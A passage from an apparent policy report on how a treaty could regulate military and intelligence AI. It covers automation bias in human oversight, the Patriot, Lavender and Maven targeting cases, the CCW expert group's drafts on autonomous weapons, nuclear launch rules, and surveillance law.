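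Other military research also suggests that people don't automatically defer to AI. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants through simulations that required moral decisions and found that they may give an AI tool's data no weight at all. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it left people some control, and if it was subject to international oversight. Advocates of a treaty could use the result on international oversight, but the survey measured what officers said they would trust, so it can't show whether they would notice a mistake.

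### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on human oversight of AI in civilian decisions. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany decided whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI system or one programmed to be fair. They followed the recommendations in 55% of cases whether or not the system was biased, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The European Commission reports that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. The fair system reduced gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected their choices.

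These professionals rejected the AI's advice almost half the time, but they didn't reject the biased advice more often than the fair advice. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that oversight works.

Discrimination is also especially hard to catch one case at a time. A single rejected loan may look reasonable, and the bias shows only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The same would apply to an intelligence program that gave one nationality higher risk scores. By contrast, if a military system targeted the wrong building, an officer with a recent photograph might recognise the mistake at once.

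### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what those policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies can make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed or controversial system by promising that a person will catch its errors. When an error gets through, the operator takes the blame, although senior officials and suppliers chose the system and decided how people would use it.

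Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could adopt the system only after democratic review of that justification and evidence.

The first part of the objection fits US policy on targeting software rather well. The policy requires no senior review of a program if a person accepts or rejects each target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems have attracted little scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement.

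One reply is that oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, cites child welfare workers who corrected bad algorithmic advice and drivers who took over from autonomous cars in danger. But the article also reports its own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. It recommends that the AI Act require tests of human oversight, which is close to Green's proposal. A second reply, which the West Point results support, is that Green's evidence comes largely from civilian officials and that trained military staff may do better.

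Another reply is that someone must be legally answerable for a strike, and removing the duty of oversight would leave fewer people to hold responsible. This is true, but the answerable person need not be the one at the screen. Command responsibility, which NSPM-11 affirms, can extend to the officer who chose the system and set the pace of work.

Democratic review is the hardest part of Green's proposal to apply here, because governments keep many military and intelligence systems secret. A parliamentary committee with security clearance might be able to carry out this review. Green's objection is strongest against a treaty that requires only a human decision, and much weaker against one that also requires evidence that the human can make a difference.

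### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot detects, tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire on them automatically. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated decision aid, and the military's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

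Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They also lacked a full communications link that could have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

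A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

So the crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire but little basis for doing so. The two accidents show that a trained person with a veto can miss the machine's errors when time is short and the machine is the main source of information. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and nobody counted the occasions when a crew rightly overruled the system.

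### Israel's targeting tools in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published allegations about an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

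Israel's military denied using AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, according to Sharma, writing for the Indian defence institute IDSA. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, says the military has procedural safeguards and promotes critical use of its systems. Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal expert who has taken part in deliberations on targets, told SIGNAL Media that another system, Gospel, is a support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard.

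The Belgian peace research group GRIP notes in *Algorithmic targeting* (2025) that the State of Palestine has asked the UN to distinguish meaningful human control from "nominal human input". This distinction is useful whatever happened in Gaza, because a commander may be free to disregard a recommendation but have no time to assess it.

The claim about 20 seconds remains in dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation, think the initial reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the important decision was how certain the system had to be, and it came before any officer looked at a name. A longer review of each name would not correct a threshold that was too low. Only the military's records of approvals and thresholds could settle the dispute.

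### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The United States has confirmed that it used AI in the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military said "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped it sift large amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). The main system was Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the military combined Maven with Anthropic's Claude to select and prioritise targets.

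US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The first figure averages about one target every 86 seconds, though each approval may have taken longer, because many people work in parallel and planners usually prepare the opening targets of a war in advance. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the people using the AI systems may have been unable to keep up, even though the systems largely worked as intended.

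The US government says that people remain in charge. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the region, as writing on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". It also describes an earlier trial in which a 20-person team using Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Needing fewer people is a major attraction of the technology, but it also means that far fewer people could notice a mistake.

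The worst known error of the war came on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab. President Trump at first blamed Iran. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

AI's role is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who blamed old satellite images, flawed intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The title of Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, overstates that report, which lists AI as only one of several causes. The Pentagon still had not published the review in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general,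 said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Even if Petraeus is right, human approval did not prevent the strike on the school. If the reports about old images are also right, an officer who checked the recommendation against the same images would have found nothing wrong. Failures of intelligence and staffing would then be as much to blame as automation bias, and the same strike might have happened without AI.

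It is also unclear whether AI makes targeting safer overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early US use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Civilian harm increased in that period, but Maven didn't necessarily cause the increase, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017.

Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about errors. The law of war lets armed forces attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to, and they have often stopped only because they could not find more. A traditional process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Even if reviewers correctly approved every one, the destruction would still be far greater than before. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this part of the argument is theoretical,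 but it describes a harm that checking individual recommendations cannot prevent.

### When human approval makes things worse

Human overseers can also cause fatal errors by rejecting a correct output. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own wrong judgement.

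Research on civilian tasks suggests the same. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, concludes that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, and that reviewers sometimes introduce errors into accurate output. This matters more as AI improves, because when a system is more accurate than its overseer, each veto could lower accuracy unless the overseer knows something the system does not.

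Human oversight also causes delay, which is a problem especially for a crew with only seconds to stop a missile. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes how direct human control conflicts with the speed that makes autonomous systems attractive, and proposes that people command the mission instead of controlling each action. That makes sense for missile defence, where the targets are objects and the threat is easy to define in advance. It is much riskier for strikes on people or buildings, because their status as lawful targets can change within minutes.

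Given these objections, a treaty should not assume that more human intervention is always safer. The objections do not justify removing people from decisions about whom to kill, because accuracy is only one reason for oversight. A person may also recognise that a lawful strike is unwise or cruel.

### What makes oversight effective

The experiments and cases suggest five conditions, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

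Reviewers need enough time to catch errors. In the Tornado case, a minute was too short to resolve a doubtful identification. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. A single minimum would suit few weapons, because a window long enough to check a building would be too long for missile defence.

The reviewer also needs information from outside the AI system. A second satellite image, a recent drone video or a call to someone near the site can reveal an error that the AI's explanation would only repeat. The Israeli experiments show that extra detail changes how people respond to AI, but they do not show that an explanation alone helps people find mistakes.

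Training probably helps, as the West Point comparison suggests. It should include practice with a system that makes mistakes, since the Patriot crew had learned to recognise threats but not false alarms. Such practice matters more when the system is reliable, because officers who have seen a long run of good recommendations have little reason to expect a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier research review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

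Workload determines whether the other conditions hold. An officer who must decide on 200 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift has an average of three minutes for each, even without breaks. None of the experiments reproduced such a workload, so reviewers may do worse in the field.

Finally, the reviewer must have real authority to refuse. That includes the power to postpone a decision, because when a photograph is old, it is often sensible to ask for a new one. The case for this condition is mostly common sense. There is little experimental evidence on it, since volunteers in a study have no commander waiting for results and no career to lose.

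### What a treaty clause would have to require

A clause that says "a human shall approve each strike" would meet none of these conditions by itself. To make the approval more than a signature, the clause could require each party to:

- test reviewers and the AI system together before use and at regular intervals afterwards, with deliberately wrong recommendations mixed in
- set a maximum caseload and a minimum review time for each kind of decision, based on those tests
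- give reviewers at least one recent source of information that the system did not use
- let reviewers refuse or postpone without a superior's permission and without being punished for it
- record what each reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided

The tests matter most because they would measure how often human reviewers miss errors, rather than leaving this to assumption. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to check that security staff are paying attention. A military test would also have to count the good recommendations that reviewers rejected, because otherwise a unit could pass by rejecting everything.

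The clause would also need to specify that if reviewers missed too many planted errors, the party must reduce their caseload, improve the information they receive or stop using the system for that task. The commander or agency head who sets the pace of work should be responsible for doing so, which would address much of Green's concern about blaming operators.

Missile defences would need a separate rule, since no crew could meet a minimum review time. The duty could fall on the commander who decides to switch on automatic mode. Tests could compare errors with and without an operator able to intervene.

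## What would the treaty have to say about military AI?

A treaty that requires tests for the people who approve a machine's recommendations would also need rules for weapons that attack without anyone's approval. States have already drafted much of the text for those rules. The parties to the CCW, the UN's convention on conventional weapons, gave a Group of Governmental Experts three years to work out the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

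The report is not binding, but it is a good base for a treaty's military clauses because the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. However, it is weaker than some earlier versions, including the 18 December draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). A treaty would need to restore some of what the group cut and add limits it never agreed on. It would also need to cover targeting software and nuclear launch, which the group's text does not address.

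### Which weapons would the treaty cover?

The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition covers a drone that searches for tanks, even if an operator has told it what kind of tank to look for. It also covers weapons that a state uses only to destroy objects or injure people, which makes the word "lethal" misleading. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) recommends deleting the word.

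The word "identify" is a bigger problem because it gives governments an argument for exempting some weapons. A July 2024 version, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered any weapon that could "select and engage" a target. With "identify" added as a third task, if a separate surveillance system found the hostile vehicles in a valley and a drone chose which ones to destroy, a government could argue that the drone did not identify anything. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, added the rule about targets set in advance to try to keep the definition from narrowing. But Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers found this inadequate.

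On the last day of the talks, in den Bosch recorded how the group understood its final definition. According to the UN's automatic transcript, the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A drone that crews normally fly by remote control would therefore count if it also had a mode for hunting targets by itself. A weapon that chooses its own targets from a whole class would count, but not one that attacks a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation that people have identified. Directive 3000.09 likewise distinguishes a model of tank from a particular tank formation.

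A treaty should state both points in its text, because governments can dispute a chair's spoken explanation more easily than a definition they have ratified.

### Prohibited weapons and uses

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or when nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. Human Rights Watch objected that this largely repeats existing law, but the rule on anticipating effects is still worth having. A vision system trained on summer photographs may behave differently in snow, and the rule would stop an army from using it there until someone knew how.

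In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed two more specific limits. One would ban developing or using autonomous weapons that react to the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. Soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering are no longer lawful targets, and a sensor may not recognise that they are in one of these states. Governments might also use these weapons in policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort, and criminals or terrorists might acquire them.

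The other limit would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The weapons could not attack things that become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location. For example, a bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in civilian service by the time a weapon reaches it. The December draft contained a similar restriction, to "military objects", but the July draft did not.

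These limits would not affect most current uses, since armed forces mainly aim autonomous weapons at objects. A drone could still destroy a tank and kill its crew, because the tank would be the target. But the ban on targeting people would rule out an automatic gun that fired at soldiers attacking a base, which Directive 3000.09 allows after senior review. The ICRC has the stronger argument here, because even at an outpost far from any civilians, where an army might consider such a gun safe, the gun would have to recognise an attacker who was trying to surrender.

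Human Rights Watch also wants to ban weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. It would add a ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The December draft required such control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack it. Without a ban, an army could field a weapon that nobody could properly control and promise to use it carefully.

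Several states oppose new prohibitions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate found no convincing case for them and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Israel considers existing law sufficient, and Türkiye does not want the group's work to become the basis for a binding agreement. Russia may be right that some autonomous weapons would reduce harm, such as one that hits a radar more precisely than a bomb would. That is a reason to regulate those weapons rather than ban them, but not a reason to permit weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate.

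The December draft also asked states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. States could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some observers saw this exception as a loophole. The chair had taken it from the treaty banning cluster munitions, but left out that treaty's reporting duties.

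The chair removed the whole paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. The chair suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations. A treaty would need it, because otherwise a party could build and sell weapons that the treaty forbade it to use.

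### The standard of human control

The December draft's main rule on oversight is that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to make the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It lists five measures for achieving this:

- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
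- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning, without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

By the last week of the talks recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Pakistan's delegate objected that the new order could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. The British delegate supported the change, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs and that human judgement is the critical part. Israel had opposed the older phrase because it might suggest continuous human control over a weapon in operation.

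Word order would matter little if a treaty also required people to exercise the control. A simple way to do this would be to apply "human" to both words, as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked.

Whether the listed measures are compulsory matters more. Canada, Australia and Israel regarded them as options to choose from depending on the circumstances. Egypt and the ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon. The ICRC pointed out that the list already allows for different circumstances because it sets no maximum area or duration. Norway's delegate praised the chair's introductory wording for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may be good diplomacy, but a court or a commander would need to know whether the measures were mandatory.

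The chair's proposal also left out the limit on the number of attacks. Denmark welcomed the omission, while Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC opposed it. The limit would be easy to apply. For example, a commander could allow a drone three attacks before it needed new authorisation.

China wanted to delete the references to scale, duration and area because it considered them too restrictive. The United States objected to other parts of the list but wanted to strengthen this one. Its delegate argued that people must actually limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, not just be able to limit them.

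### A drone that loses its radio link

Three rival standards have been proposed for a treaty, and one example shows how they differ. An army sends a drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles in an area ten kilometres square over two hours. After 20 minutes, jamming cuts its radio link. The drone then detects a vehicle that matches its target profile.

Human Rights Watch and many states want meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and influence each use of force enough to make it lawful and attributable. Once the drone loses its link, nobody can see the vehicle or cancel the attack, so under this standard the drone should normally break off. It might continue if the limits set before launch were so tight that the commander's original judgement still covered this attack. The ICRC accepts this kind of control because, in its view, the law requires people to control a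 weapon's effects but not necessarily the weapon itself. Sri Lanka's delegate wanted continuous oversight, which would rule out the attack.

Under the standard of context-appropriate human judgement and control, the answer depends on where the drone is. Over an empty desert, the limits on target, time and area might be enough. Over farmland with villages, a commander would probably need to see the vehicle first, and if that was impossible the drone should stop. However, a timer that disabled the drone at the end of its two hours would satisfy the December draft's deactivation rule. Unless another rule applied, the drone could keep attacking for the remaining 100 minutes.

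The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," leaves it mainly to the Defense Department to decide whether a drone that has lost contact may attack. The drone could attack if senior officials had approved it for missions without a link and it was still within the time and area the commander intended. The law of war would still apply, so a commander could not send it into a busy town and ignore the risk to civilians. But neither the department's directive nor the phrase would require the drone to stop because it had lost contact.

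If every weapon had to stop when it lost contact with its operators, an enemy could defeat it with a cheap jammer. Singapore's delegate also cited missile defence, which leaves too little time for meaningful intervention. Finland's delegate noted that every weapon has a point of no return, although a drone's own software may be able to call off an attack when its operators no longer can.

The American delegation proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an attack "to the extent feasible". Under that wording, a government could argue that jamming had made intervention unfeasible in exactly the cases where a rule was needed.

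A treaty could require states to plan before launch for a weapon losing contact. A disconnected weapon might be allowed to continue only against objects that are military by nature, within its set time and area, and only where the commander had good reason to expect no civilians. Otherwise it would have to return or disable itself. This is compatible with current technology, since China's delegate said some small systems already deactivate when they lose their connection.

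### What the September report left out

The group's final report dropped several safeguards, partly because the United States and Russia insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists most of the dropped safeguards. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the rule on reviewing targets was also dropped.

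| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | Missing, but back by July 2026 | Removed |
| Explainability and traceability | Missing, but back by July 2026 | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Removed |
| Human review of AI-identified targets | No explicit rule, but a person must assess legal obligations | Removed, according to the *Post* |
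| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | References removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of war | Narrowed |

A weapon is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it consistently works as intended. The July draft required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be both predictable and reliable. Without that requirement, a commander must still be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, but the treaty would set no separate standard for the weapon itself. An army could field a drone that sometimes mistook tractors for tanks in fog, and any dispute would be about whether the commander should have foreseen the mistake. A predictability requirement could have prevented the army from using the drone in fog.

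Some delegations reasonably objected that these words were not agreed terms in the law of war and that states did not share an interpretation of them. The chair acknowledged this objection on 3 September. "Adequately" predictable is also vague. A treaty could define the requirement through tests. Each party would have to record a weapon's error rates in specified conditions and could not use the weapon in untested conditions.

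Explainability and traceability matter mostly after something goes wrong. If a weapon hits a tractor, investigators need to find out whether the sensor failed, the software misclassified the tractor or an operator entered the wrong area. Without a duty to make such findings possible, a state could truthfully report that it did not know why the weapon had fired, and nobody could correct the fault or show who was responsible.

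Dropping ethical considerations from the text has less legal effect. The December draft called for "due regard" to them without specifying what anyone had to do, and the United Arab Emirates wanted to keep ethics clearly separate from legal duties. But the phrase gave commanders a reason to hold back from a lawful attack, such as one on exhausted soldiers who were retreating but had not surrendered. A treaty that keeps only the legal test would not require its parties to consider anything else.

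The effect of removing the human review rule depends on what the rule would have required. If a person had to check every target before an attack, it would have prohibited most autonomous operation, including a ship's automatic defence against missiles. If a person only had to check the types of target the software would look for, many armies could comply already. The rule would have made the most difference when one AI system found targets and passed them to weapons that attacked by themselves. If a program identified 40 missile launchers, a person would have had to look at all 40 before the drones left. Under the adopted text, a commander might only have to set limits in advance.

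If design and development are removed from the treaty, it will apply only after a weapon has been built. Designers decide whether an operator can confine the weapon to a set area, see what it has detected or cancel an attack. If it arrives without those functions, the operator can do little except refuse to use it, and the army will already have paid for it.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text narrows the applicable law to the law of war. The chair later described the text as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", a wider phrase that the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate understood that phrase to include human rights law where it applies in war. If the chair's description is accurate, the text may narrow the law less than Human Rights Watch suggests. Neither version would protect people from autonomous weapons that police use in peacetime.

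The adopted text still requires human control and judgement and restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Human Rights Watch considers it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### Duties before, during and after use

Control during an attack depends heavily on preparation. The December draft asks states to conduct legal reviews of new weapons and of significant modifications, test them in realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce data bias and automation bias. But it introduces all of these measures with "should". Acheson reports that some observers wanted them to be obligations, and wanted new training after each significant software update. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to remove the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the start of this part, arguing that the measures should themselves become legal requirements.

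A treaty should make at least testing and training mandatory. If an update changes how a drone distinguishes a military lorry from a civilian one, the operator's old training may be worse than none, because it creates false confidence.

While a weapon is active, the main danger is that circumstances change. Norway's delegate cited the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which may require a commander to reconsider an attack that was lawful at launch. If refugees enter the area, someone must be able to recall the weapon, or must have limited it beforehand so that it will not endanger them.

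The weapon might also change its own behaviour. The December draft bars significant changes to the weapon's mission without human intervention, so a drone that learned to associate lorries with missile launchers could not add lorries to its targets by itself. Israel's delegate wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate the law of war, arguing that lawful updates can take place within limits set in advance. China also wanted to allow reliable advance authorisation. Both points are fair for a change of route, but a new type of target should need a new decision by a person.

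An unused weapon may still be dangerous after an operation ends. The United States suggested a duty, based on a CCW protocol on mines, to neutralise weapons where feasible once they no longer serve the military purpose they were activated for. The December draft would also require states to have effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law of war, though how outsiders could check compliance with either duty is a separate problem.

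### Who is responsible?

Under the December draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States must also ensure that individuals are accountable, in part by keeping weapons within a responsible human chain of command. These principles have wide support, but they don't specify who is accountable for a particular strike. Sri Lanka's delegate warned that if control became purely technical, it would be very hard to hold a commander criminally liable for an algorithm's failure, since war crimes require intent and knowledge.

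A treaty can define duties clearly enough that neglecting them is a breach, though it cannot create intent where a commander had none. It could require each party to name, before each operation, one person to authorise the weapon's targets, area and duration, and another to supervise it. The person who approved the weapon for service would be accountable for any known faults they ignored.

The treaty would also need to specify who can authorise software changes. Belgium's delegate noticed that a rule allowing "a human" to authorise a change in a weapon's mission could let an employee of the manufacturer do it. Belgium proposed specifying a human who operates the system, which would keep the decision with someone who knows where the weapon is and who else is there.

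### Software that recommends targets

All these clauses would miss much of the AI that armed forces use to choose targets. A program that proposes buildings as targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon under any version of the group's definition, because a person intervenes before the attack. This gives armies an incentive to add an "accept" button to an autonomous drone, which would take it outside the treaty even if the officer pressed the button every few seconds without looking properly.

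A treaty could define human intervention more carefully, so that a person's approval would take a weapon outside the definition of an autonomous weapon only if that person had the time, information and authority to refuse. This would not regulate targeting software that is not connected to a weapon, so the treaty would need a separate clause for decision-support software.

Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium until states ensure that people have meaningful control over all systems used in military operations. Such control includes keeping the systems' speed and scale within what users can mentally process and preventing life-and-death decisions from becoming automated in practice. Human Rights Watch also wants all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, four qualities that the CCW group removed from its text on weapons.

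The moratorium is unlikely to attract the states that rely most on this software. Applying the requirements to all military systems would be too broad, because a program that orders spare parts needs less oversight than one that recommends people to kill. A narrower clause could cover any software that identifies, ranks or recommends people or objects for attack, or estimates the civilian harm an attack would cause. It would apply whether the software was part of a weapon, ran on a headquarters computer or came from an intelligence agency.

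For these systems, the treaty could require reviewer tests, caseload limits and independent information so that reviewers properly check what they approve. It would also need to cover settings chosen earlier, such as the minimum confidence level at which the software proposes a target. A senior officer should approve each threshold and be accountable for it.

Governments might object that such a clause would discourage software that protects civilians, such as tools that warn when a hospital is near a target. A treaty could put fewer conditions on tools that only give warnings. But if officers treated the absence of a warning as permission to strike, the software would be influencing the attack and the full rules should apply. Without those rules, an outdated list of hospitals could lead officers to strike a hospital.

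### Nuclear launch

The CCW deals with conventional weapons, so rules on nuclear launch do not belong in its text. A context-based standard would also be unsuitable for nuclear launch. States can reasonably disagree about how much human control a missile defence system needs, but it is hard to think of a context in which software should decide to start a nuclear war.

A separate article or protocol could prohibit using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon without a decision by an authorised person. It should also address the risk that a leader relies on a machine's false warning, which the Lima statement does not cover. It could forbid a launch based only on an AI system's warning and require confirmation from a source independent of that system.

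A nuclear-armed state might object that it would have only minutes to respond to an attack, and that waiting for confirmation could leave it unable to retaliate. This is a serious objection to the second sentence, particularly for a country whose weapons might not survive a first strike. It is a much weaker objection to the first sentence, because a person can still decide quickly, and nobody can undo a mistaken launch.

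Keeping the nuclear rule separate would also let states join one agreement without the other. In a single treaty, the resistance nuclear-armed states showed to the 2025 UN resolution could also delay the rules on drones and targeting software.

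## What would the treaty have to say about intelligence AI?

An intelligence agency can harm people without attacking them. It can collect their messages, rank them as possible threats and put them on a watchlist, after which they may lose a visa or face questioning at every border. Most of this happens in peacetime, when the law of war does not apply, and the people affected rarely learn the reason. Unlike a bombed school, a wrong score in a secret database usually leaves no evidence that journalists and UN investigators can examine. The treaty would therefore need separate intelligence clauses that do not depend on victims complaining.

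Although the AI Act excludes national security, other law already regulates surveillance. The most detailed source is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case that journalists and rights groups brought after Edward Snowden revealed American and British surveillance programmes. It concerned bulk interception, in which an agency captures large volumes of communications, mostly international ones, and searches them afterwards. The court allowed this but required "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive must authorise the operation at the outset, and the state must assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. The operation must also be supervised while it runs and independently reviewed afterwards.

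The judgment's stage-by-stage approach suits AI well, though the judgment is about interception and has no force outside Europe. The court held that the right to privacy applies from the moment of interception, and that the need for safeguards grows as the process continues. The British government had argued that the only meaningful intrusion came when the agency selected communications for examination. By that reasoning, an agency could claim that software that scanned a million messages had intruded on nobody until an analyst opened one.

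### Collection

Human oversight of collection means that someone outside the agency decides whether it may collect the data. The European Court of Human Rights does not require a judge, but the authorising body must know the operation's purpose and which communication routes the agency is likely to tap. *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the court's press release on its judgment, lists ministerial approval of warrants as one of three defects in the British law of the time. The UK has since replaced that law.

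An EU directive requires governments to screen passenger name records, the booking details that airlines give them, for links to terrorism and serious crime. In Ligue des droits humains, its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country may not screen flights within the EU unless it faces a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable. The court also cut the normal retention period from five years to six months. An agency could delete the records on time and still keep a model trained on them, so a treaty should specify whether a duty to delete data extends to models.

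Approval to collect data does not necessarily cover what software later does with it. *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, by New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security (Horsley, 2026), explains that a warrant there authorises the intrusion, not the use of AI as such. An agency might get a warrant to collect travel records for one investigation and later use them to build a program that scores every traveller. A treaty could require new approval for each new automated use of existing data.

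Agencies can also buy data, a practice that the OECD's *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities* (2022) left for future work, along with access to public data and voluntary disclosures. The declaration was the first intergovernmental agreement on safeguards for access to personal data for policing and national security. The EU and all 38 OECD members, including the United States and Israel, adopted it. It calls for a legal basis, prior approval that is stricter for more serious intrusions, independent oversight and a way to seek redress. But it describes these principles as drawn from members' existing laws and practices, so members had little to change.

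That gap matters more with AI, because a program can combine location data from an advertising company with public posts to reveal where someone worships or whom they meet. The Council of Europe's working draft on surveillance, *Modernised Convention 108* (2022), has a better definition for a treaty because it covers data collected for another purpose once a state uses them for surveillance.

### Automated selection

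Next, software selects the material a person will see. In the British system described by the European Court of Human Rights, it first discarded the communications least likely to be valuable, then ran complex queries on the rest to produce an index. Analysts could examine only items on the index, and the agency had to discard everything else.

Horsley found that New Zealand's two agencies had approached AI cautiously. They used it for tasks such as sorting large or complex data for further human analysis, and neither relied on its outputs for decisions. But if a program ranks 50,000 people and analysts have time to investigate only 200, the ranking largely determines whom the agency investigates, even though people make every formal decision.

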